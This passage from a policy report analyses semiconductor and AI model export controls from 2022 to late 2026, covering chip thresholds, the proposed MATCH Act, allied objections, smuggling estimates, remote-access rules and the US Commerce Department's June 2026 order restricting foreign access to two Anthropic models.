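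The extra work would probably be manageable. When the Netherlands introduced its 2023 controls, it expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that. The lists have grown since, but they cover large machines made by a handful of companies, and officials could telephone each other about a doubtful order. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain. When a tool has only two or three suppliers, the other governments would learn from a denial notification which company had just lost a customer. They would have to keep that information from their own companies, which would obviously benefit from it.

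### Uneven costs

Allies hesitate mainly because they lose sales, and consultation would not change that. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that American controls impose uneven economic costs on allies, and that the United States must acknowledge and offset these costs if it wants cooperation to last. In Japan's debate over the 2023 controls, some policymakers and business leaders worried that following the United States would provoke China and hurt companies that relied on Chinese customers.

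The sales figures support him. About half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024, after Japan's controls had taken effect. China provided 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026, as Zhang reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). These figures also show that the 2023 controls left much of this trade unrestricted, so allies could lose much more if the controls tighten.

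American toolmakers have also lost business, because they gave up servicing work in China that their Dutch and Japanese competitors kept. This is why ChinaTalk counts fairness among the motives for pressing allies to do more. But unlike American companies, which lose business under their own government's policy, Dutch companies are being asked to give up business for a policy that their government partly disagrees with.

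Park adds that allies find it harder to sustain cooperation when American policy is uncertain. He cites reports of disagreement within the Trump administration over whether Nvidia should keep selling China the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. A Japanese official asked to block sales of etching tools to China could reasonably wonder why an American company should keep selling AI chips there.

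### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would set a deadline instead of relying on persuasion. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House and the Senate in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main controls. The first would ban exports of immersion lithography machines to anyone in China. An early version also banned cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures, but an amendment removed them. Under the second, officials would by default refuse equipment, spare parts and servicing to all facilities of five Chinese companies: the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and the technology company Huawei.

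American agencies would have 60 days after the bill became law to identify the equipment and facilities it covered. The United States would have 150 days to persuade allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt equivalent controls. The Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days under certain conditions. If the allies did not adopt equivalent controls in time, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule. ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on American technology, so they could face fines or lose access to it if they violated the controls.

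The bill would also write the existing American equipment controls into law, so that a later president could not drop them in a trade deal. This partly answers Park's worry about American reliability, but it covers only equipment, so the president could still allow chip sales.

Supporters expect the limits on servicing to have the largest effect. Some experts think the most advanced tools in China would stop working within a year without servicing from ASML and Tokyo Electron. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who service the tools are Chinese and live in China, so chipmakers could hire them directly. Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers, especially the lasers in lithography machines, but unauthorised suppliers already sell many parts and a Beijing company makes lasers. China's own etching and deposition tools are at or near the standard that advanced chips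 require, and a ban would give Chinese chipmakers another reason to buy them. The effect of a servicing ban is therefore uncertain, but it would probably be larger for lithography than for etching.

ASML's chief financial officer warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). These are ASML's own figures, and it has an interest in stopping the US MATCH Act. IO+ also reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new sales would take time to have an effect.

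James Lewis, who designed one of the producers' clubs described earlier, expects the bill to fail with allies. Writing for the think tank CEPA, he notes that the Wassenaar Arrangement took almost three years to negotiate, at a time when the United States led a willing alliance. European governments now see Russia as their main security problem and distrust the United States, and he thinks threats will not persuade them to help with China. Wassenaar was a larger task, with 33 founding members and a full set of rules. But even the 2023 deal, with two allies and two short lists, took nine to eleven months to produce enforceable controls, and the bill would allow at most eight.

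The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, saying that export control decisions must remain national and that it preferred case-by-case licensing and voluntary cooperation. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of POLITICO's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered closer coordination on an equal footing.

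The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill, but neither chamber had passed it by early December 2026. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence act, which Congress rarely fails to pass. Three House committee chairmen called for this on 12 November, and a spokeswoman for Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, told The Epoch Times on 25 November that she expected it to happen. The same day, the Dutch foreign minister told reporters in Beijing that his government was focused on stopping it.

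## US chip controls since 2022: changing thresholds, smuggling and rented computing

The United States has rewritten its rules on AI chips several times since October 2022, mostly without waiting for other governments to agree. It could do this because the foreign direct product rule let it require export licenses for chips made in Taiwan as well as those made at home. The first version, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was a unilateral control, which the bureau promised to replace if one of the multilateral export control regimes adopted its own. The American rule is still in place four years later, and its history shows how often controls on AI chips have to change and how much one government can do without a multilateral regime.

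### The first thresholds and the A800

The October 2022 rule required a licence to send China any chip that met two thresholds. One was a processing performance of 4,800 on the measure BIS now calls TPP. The other was the chip's data transfer speed to other chips, which Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives as 600 gigabytes per second. Transfer speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave the processors idle.

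Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, met both tests. It performed 312 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By early November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia had extra time to prepare because the government had already restricted the A100 by letter in late August.

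In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with its newer chip, the H100, and sold the slower-linked version in China as the H800. The H100's TPP shows how much the rule let through. At eight bits, the chip can do about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second. In each one it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so BIS counts it as two operations:

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

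Nvidia advertises a figure about twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation, a gain BIS does not count. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, more than three times the threshold, and was legal to sell only because its links to other chips were slower.

### Performance density and the H20

BIS closed this gap in October 2023, a year after the first rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the test for link speed, so any data centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, including the A800 and the H800.

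The bureau also expected buyers to combine several smaller chips, so it added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or more. Below that, BIS created a middle band for chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. A company could sell these chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for objections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this a "gray zone" for chips that complied with the wording of the rule but defeated its purpose.

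Within weeks there were reports of another Nvidia chip for China, the H20. It performs 296 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 32 below the middle band's threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9. That is also too low for the band's other test, so Nvidia could sell the chip without notifying BIS.

The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing performance, so it is a poor chip for training large models. But it reads data from memory faster than the H100, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350, and BIS's thresholds did not measure memory speed. A chip answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so the H20 is good for running models that have already been trained.

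The US government told Nvidia by letter in April 2025 that the H20 needed an export licence, almost 18 months after the October 2023 rule. A letter is faster than a new regulation, but it gives other governments no published entry to copy into their own lists. By July the US government had changed its position and said it would license the sales.

The 2023 rule also covered buyers outside China. A Chinese company could have ordered chips through a subsidiary or a trader in another country, so BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they were buying from. Its default was to approve sales to most of the added countries and refuse sales to Chinese companies.

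Some exporters had asked for more notice of new rules. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and components. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment, announced months in advance, suggest that BIS was right.

### Quotas for most of the world

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to control AI chip exports worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for every destination, with exceptions that depended on the country. The rule also covered some model weights.

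There were three tiers:

- **Trusted allies.** Buyers in 18 countries and territories could have as many chips as they wanted. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists them, and they include Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.
- **Arms-embargoed countries.** BIS would presume refusal for China and 22 others, and for Macau.
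- **Everyone else.** Each country had a default quota of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave satisfactory security commitments could receive up to twice as much.

One buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large data centre companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and put no more than 7% in any other single country.

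Like a club, the Diffusion Rule gave trusted countries easier access to chips, but the United States chose the members and gave them no vote. The rule left most of the EU out of the top tier, although all 27 EU countries trade freely with each other and share an export control list. It also left out 24 of the Australia Group's 42 member countries, including Switzerland, Poland and India. The United States had trusted these governments for years with confidential information about refused exports of chemical and biological goods, but the rule would have rationed their chips.

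The American chip industry also objected. In comments to the government, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) called the rule poorly calibrated and said it imposed quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products", including older chips already in use around the world.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) notes that BIS announced no replacement. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, so it remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months.

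### Letting the H200 into China

In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy towards China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) still requires a licence, but ends the presumption of refusal for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100, more than six times that of the H20, and faster memory than either. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, only just qualifies.

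Some of the rule's conditions are meant to protect American customers. The seller must show that exports will not delay orders in the United States, and its shipments of the chip to China can't exceed half of its shipments to American users. A US laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm their performance. The Chinese buyer must screen its remote users, and the seller must tell BIS about any of those users based in China, Russia and certain other countries.

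The cap could still allow a lot of computing. If Nvidia sold 200,000 H200s in the United States, it could seek licences to export 100,000 to China. That would be twice the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule's default quota would have allowed a country such as Poland.

BIS continued to presume that it would refuse licences for chips going to Chinese companies' data centres outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Kuala Lumpur. This makes little sense if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, although American officials may find it easier to make a deal with one buyer than to trace chips through several countries.

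### Rules, workarounds and yearly meetings

| American rule | Main test | Workaround | Time until the workaround appeared | Time until the United States responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2022** | Performance of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A800, then H800 | One month | 12 months |
| **October 2023** | TPP and performance density | H20 | About a month | 18 months |
| **October 2023** | Chips sold to Chinese companies anywhere | Renting chips abroad | Already possible | 37 months |
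| **January 2025** | Country quotas | None needed | BIS dropped the rule after four months | Formal repeal after 22 months |
| **January 2026** | Case-by-case review below a TPP of 21,000 | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| **November 2026** | 12 million TPP of rented computing | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

A body that amended its list once a year would have been slower. If the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted the American thresholds at their plenary in December 2022, when the A800 was already on sale, they could have corrected them at the next plenary, in December 2023. The United States has usually taken five to 14 months to enact Wassenaar's decisions. At that pace, the correction would have taken effect between May 2024 and February 2025, six to 15 months after the actual US correction, assuming Russia had not objected.

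The silence procedure that the Australia Group uses between meetings would save some of this time, as would a standing group of engineers with the authority to adjust a threshold within limits that members had already agreed. But the need for consensus did not cause the longest delays in the table. The United States took 18 months to restrict the H20 and three years to restrict rented computing, although it needed no other country's approval for either. American officials disagreed about whether to act. In announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets as a sign of a split within the government.

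Publishing a threshold also shows chip designers what limit to stay below. A group of countries like the Australia Group could write a better threshold than the first American one, but companies would still design chips to fall just under it.

### 758 chips

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose quickly up the list of AI chip importers as the controls on China tightened. National Law Review links this partly to companies building data centres there to serve Chinese customers. For years BIS had advised that renting out computing power needed no licence, since the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In May 2025 it warned only that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of weapons or military intelligence use.

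The November 2026 rule set its limit for renting to such companies at 12 million TPP. In H100s, this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore exceeds the limit with its 758th H100, or with its 223rd B300, a newer Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 54,000. As chips get faster, it will take fewer of them to exceed the limit unless BIS raises it.

Suppose a Malaysian data centre owns 2,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a company in Beijing. Those chips provide about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the limit. Renting the company another 100 would raise the total to 12.7 million and require a licence, even though the data centre bought the chips lawfully and none of them has moved. Splitting the 800 chips between two connected sites wouldn't avoid the requirement, because BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers" that work as one. The chips also count if the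 data centre rents them to a Singaporean firm that it knows is training a model for the company in Beijing.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if the exporter reports it. The rule does not cover chips in the United States, since nobody has exported them, so its terms would still allow a Chinese company to rent 1,000 H100s in Texas.

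A customer could also stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected companies. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among others, including some in other countries. To prevent this, providers or their governments would have to tell each other whom they had turned away. Australia Group members do this for listed goods through denial notifications, but the American rule sets up no similar system for rented computing.

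WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal power to impose every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer authority over cloud services, but Congress had not passed the bill. BIS tried to avoid the problem by regulating the chips, treating a data centre's change of customer as a transfer of the hardware within the country, which its existing rules cover.

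BIS also says the October 2023 rule already imposed part of this restriction, by requiring a licence if a Chinese company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. National Law Review's account openly mocks this claim, because companies had built a business on the opposite view. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that broke the older requirement, as BIS now reads it, to report themselves. Other governments would find it hard to copy a control whose legal basis American lawyers question, especially as most allies have narrower export laws than the US.

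### Concentrated production, scattered ownership

Whether a small club could control AI chips depends on how many companies supply them. Belfield argues that the supply chain is unusually easy to control because many of its steps involve only one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers. If nuclear export controls can work for a valve with 59 makers, chip controls should be able to work for extreme ultraviolet machines, which have one maker, and high-bandwidth memory, which has three major ones.

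The supply chain for chips starts with a few companies and ends with hundreds. The factory sells chips to server builders, who sell servers to distributors, cloud companies and data centres, and many of these buyers can resell the servers or rent them out. Critics who say that supply is widely spread are referring to the stages after production.

Both descriptions are accurate. A single government can stop ASML from shipping a machine, and a few governments can decide which chips reach the market and who buys them first. They have much less control over who buys them next. A distributor in Singapore can sell 50 servers to a company in Malaysia, which can send them to China or let customers use them remotely from China. Neither company has to make anything, so Belfield's count does not include them.

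In its November 2026 rule, BIS singled out Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries for licence requirements because it sees a higher risk of diversion there. Holland & Knight reports a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. None of these six countries manufactures the leading AI chips, and none belongs to the Australia Group or the Wassenaar Arrangement. A group of producer countries could set the rules for first sales but would need help from countries like these to track where the chips ended up.

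The United States has so far relied more on pressure than on membership. Legal 500 reports that BIS may impose import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export control status on countries that tolerate evasion. When BIS reviews licences, it will also consider how good a country's own controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement, so these governments have something to gain by helping.

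Concentration does not prevent all evasion, even in manufacturing. In 2024 investigators found that processors made by TSMC had ended up in AI chips from Huawei, a Chinese company that TSMC was not allowed to supply, apparently through another customer's order. The following January, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip factories to check more carefully who had designed an advanced chip. BIS tightened those checks in November 2026. A designer from outside a set of trusted countries now needs BIS's approval before a factory can treat its orders as ordinary, and Holland & Knight notes that Israel is outside the set. Still, the government has only a few factories to supervise, while it would have to follow hundreds of resellers.

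Ansari warns that the concentration in manufacturing is temporary. He estimates that hardware features that could verify a chip's use would take up to four years to develop and four more to spread widely, and production may be less concentrated by then.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate relied heavily on press investigations and known cases, so it involves a judgement about how many cases went undiscovered.

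The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to estimate that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States blocked the H20 in April 2025. Contracts are better evidence than sellers' claims, but they record agreed sales, which may differ from what was delivered. The three months after a sudden ban may also not be typical of the rest of the year.

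Prosecutions give firmer but much smaller figures for smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Cases like this establish only a minimum for smuggling, and their number depends on how many investigators the government assigns.

Another method is to compare the chips that a country imports with those running in its known data centres. This could cover a whole market without relying on confessions. But the missing chips might be in storage, in a private facility or on their way to a lawful buyer, and finding out requires good records from both the manufacturer and the data centres.

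The Singapore company Megaspeed shows how difficult the distinction can be. It runs data centres in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). The company denies sending any to China and says its business is lawful. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the purchases would come to about 120,000 chips, close to the think tank's median estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Whether they counted as smuggled would depend on where they were, but a Chinese developer might find them about as useful in Malaysia as in China.

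Investigating a suspected violation can also take years. The US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity and asked Nvidia for its sales records. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that in 2025 officials visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, and the government opened a criminal investigation. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by June 2025. The investigation was still going on in November 2026, and no court had found any wrongdoing by Megaspeed.

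Smuggling at the median estimate would weaken the controls without making them pointless. Smugglers charge more than Nvidia, their customers get no official support or repairs, and it is hard to assemble tens of thousands of identical chips for one training run from small illegal shipments. At the top of the range, smuggled chips could supply several large data centres. It is unclear from the evidence which estimate is closer to the truth, so a club would have good reason to begin with a shared record of serial numbers and sales.

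### What DeepSeek shows

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones on many tests. A month later it released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Many commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed.

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, or a little under two months. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. The figure excludes earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and chip purchases, so it is not the cost of reproducing DeepSeek's work from scratch.

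The choice of chip matters more than the price when judging the controls. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023. If DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as it says, V3 is evidence that the 2022 thresholds were badly set, because they let China buy a chip with the H100's full processing speed. V3 provides little evidence about the 2023 rule, which banned sales of the H800 but did not remove those already in China. A control on new sales will usually take years to fully affect a buyer who has stocked up.

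V3 shows that engineers can partly compensate for worse hardware. DeepSeek set aside part of each chip to manage communication, which reduced the time lost to the H800's slower links. The October 2022 rule had assumed that slow links were enough to make a chip safe to sell, evidently wrongly. But companies with more chips can use the same techniques on a larger scale, so an efficient developer with 2,000 chips may catch up with last year's best model while a rival with 100,000 builds the next one.

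American officials have accused DeepSeek of seeking restricted chips through shell companies, while Nvidia has said that DeepSeek used H800s it had bought lawfully. DeepSeek's success does not prove that it smuggled chips, because outsiders can't tell from a finished model which chips the company used to train it. A company that had used smuggled chips would also have every reason to leave them out of its report.

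DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and that money had never been an obstacle. He may have exaggerated his difficulties, but he had nothing obvious to gain by telling Chinese readers that American policy was working.

### Do the controls rely too much on hardware?

The best evidence that the controls work is how much trouble Chinese companies take to get around them. They have bought weaker chips designed for the Chinese market, paid smugglers and rented computing abroad. The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report that Chinese AI companies hurried to reserve capacity in foreign data centres in November 2026, ahead of the new rule. They would have had less reason to do so if Chinese chips were as good and as plentiful as American ones. Even a successful workaround takes money and time, and the developer can't count on the same supply next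 year.

None of this shows that the delay is long enough to justify the controls. Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in the matter, argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. President Trump has also defended sales of chips below the top level. "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," he said on the day BIS announced the remote access rule, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026). On this view, Chinese companies that can buy good American chips will have less reason to buy Chinese ones. But they can also use the American chips to build better models, and the government has no agreed way to weigh these effects against each other.

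Chatham House, the London policy institute, has argued that American controls rely too much on hardware. The rule's history mostly supports this criticism. BIS measured operations per second but first overlooked links between chips that engineers could work around, then memory speed, and then remote users. It made each correction after companies had adapted. A model also depends on data, methods and skilled people, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given result.

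This is a better argument against relying on chip controls alone than against having them. Methods spread through published papers and people who change jobs, and a licensing office cannot control what researchers remember. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods that a government can count and withhold.

The controls are weakest once a model has been trained, because a company needs a large group of fast, well-connected chips to train a leading model but can run it on older or slower chips spread across many places. A hardware club could therefore make training a new model slower and more expensive for a Chinese developer, but it could do little about a finished model that the developer had downloaded or copied.

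## Export controls on AI models and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

To license an export, officials need a parameter they can measure, an exporter they can hold responsible and a moment when the item is transferred. Exports of fermenters and chips meet all three requirements. AI models meet them less well, especially when customers use the models over a network.

| | Parameter | Exporter | Moment of transfer |
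|---|---|---|---|
| **Fermenter** | Volume in litres | The manufacturer | Shipment |
| **AI chip** | Total processing performance | The seller of the chip or server | Shipment |
| **Model weights** | Computing used in training, or results in tests | Anyone who holds a copy | Sending the file |
| **Access to a model** | As for weights, but safeguards also matter | The company running the model | Unclear: opening an account, or each answer |

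The United States has tried to control both model weights and access to models. In January 2025 it added the weights of the largest unpublished models to its export control list, but it never enforced that control. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use two of its models, then withdrew the order after 18 days.

### The 2025 control on weights

The January 2025 entry, numbered 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights. An H100 chip can do about 989.5 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second. If chips run at 40% of that speed during training, a plausible rate, the threshold works out as:

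10²⁶ ÷ (989.5 trillion × 0.4) ≈ 250 billion chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours

A developer would need 20,000 H100s for nearly five months. That is about 25 times the computing that DeepSeek reported using for V3.

BIS called the amount of computing power used to train a model "a reasonable proxy" for how well the model performs, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. The proxy was also practical, because developers set a computing budget before training and so know in advance whether they will need a licence. BIS did not control smaller models because they were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

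The entry covered weights because someone who has them can more easily remove a model's safeguards, and because a leak cannot be undone. BIS therefore set a presumption of denial for licences outside the 18 trusted countries and territories. An American company could have stored its weights in its own data centre in Poland if it met the security conditions, but BIS would probably have refused a licence to send a copy to a Polish company. The rule also covered weights made abroad on chips subject to American export controls, so a French developer could have needed an American licence to send its own model to an Indian customer.

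The entry exempted published weights and, within limits, models that developers made by training a published model further. BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks, and it knew of no open model trained above the threshold.

The second exemption covered any closed model that scored below the best open model on widely used benchmarks, since a buyer had no reason to steal a model when a better one could be downloaded. A foreign company could therefore shrink the American control list by publishing a strong model, without any government's approval.

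BIS put no new restriction on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send questions to the model. BIS wanted foreigners to benefit from the best models while the weights stayed in secure places.

After announcing in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, BIS sent a partial repeal for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The entry was therefore still in the regulations that June, when the Commerce Department decided that two American models were too dangerous for foreigners to use, but the department acted under a different power. The November 2026 rule deleted the entry. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

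### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic first released its Mythos model to a small group in April 2026. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so selected companies and agencies used it to repair their systems under Project Glasswing. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a weaker version for the public, Fable 5.

Amazon and other companies then warned the government that users could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. It received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model.

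The department had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. It often sends these letters to chip companies about specific Chinese buyers, and they tend to come before public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In the Australia Group's terms, the letter to Anthropic was a catch-all control, but unlike the letters to chip companies, it applied to all foreigners worldwide.

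The order also applied to foreigners in the United States. American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so Anthropic's foreign engineers needed a licence. The 2025 weights control had exempted employees of American and allied companies from this rule.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. An email address and a payment card don't establish a customer's nationality.

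Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relented. A second letter let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The letter did not mention Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a short list of partners at the government's request, without any published order.

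The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, while Anthropic worked with the government on extending access to Mythos 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

The government never published a test that the models had failed or that a repaired model would have to pass. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and that assessing them was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter (S&P Global, 2026). Licence applications normally go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but is-informed letters don't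 have to.

### Was access to a model an export?

Lawyers raised three main objections, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out.

**Models as technology.** American export law controls "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The plans for a missile engine count as technology because the engine is controlled. The letter did not say which item Mythos or Fable was needed to develop, produce or use.

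**Access as a transfer.** BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown also sees the Remote Access Security Act, then still before Congress, as a sign that BIS lacked the power to control remote access. BIS relied on a similarly broad reading of its powers when it restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, but in that case the hardware, at least, had been exported.

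The letter cites two legal grounds. The first allows controls where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities made this risk real, but finds no precedent for using this ground to require licences for every foreigner regardless of country. The second ground allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

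Rozenshtein thought the government's legal authority was plausible. He suggested that each answer from a model might count as technology if it helped someone build a controlled item. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog replied that the letter restricted the models themselves, and that answers a model has not yet given cannot have been released to anyone.

The distinction between exporting a model's answers and exporting access to the model would matter to an export-control club like the Australia Group. If each answer is an export, a cooking recipe needs no licence but instructions for making a nerve agent might, and the company would have to tell the two kinds of answer apart millions of times a day. Officials could license each customer once if access is the export, but the control would then also cover harmless answers such as recipes.

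An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. A control on model weights could face a different challenge in American courts, because publishing weights may count as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds this legal question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

The government still claimed this power after the withdrawal. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system under which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order, implying that BIS might send another letter to a company that did not take part.

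### What allies were told

Allied governments and companies lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) adds that the users had no contractual remedy. The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it within days. The 26 June letter restored access only to American institutions, and European officials complained about depending on decisions made in Washington.

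The Australia Group's no-undercut commitment covers only approvals. Members don't have to consult each other before refusing a sale, so even full membership of a similar group would not have entitled Europeans to a warning. The Australia Group rarely needs such a rule, because a buyer who is refused a fermenter is no worse off than before. But refusing access to an AI model can cut off a hospital or power company that already relies on it. A similar group for AI models would therefore need to require members to warn each other before cutting off an existing service, except perhaps in an emergency.

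G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models, mainly to strengthen their cyber defences, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. In their joint statement, they promised to coordinate more closely on AI and asked officials to study how AI affects finance and jobs.

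The United States also used the phrase "trusted partners" for its own arrangements. The 2 June executive order directed officials to work with developers to choose trusted partners for early access, and Lutnick's letter of 26 June used the phrase for the institutions in the annex. By early July, foreign users in practice had to seek access through Anthropic and the US government, which were discussing a wider group that included international partners. This was much less than the shared scheme leaders had discussed at Evian, because the US government still decided who was trusted.

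Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea is an American ally and belongs to all four export control regimes. If the South Korean government trusts the company and the US government doesn't, a list of trusted countries would not settle the disagreement, and a scheme would need some other way to do so.

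### Computing thresholds and capability tests

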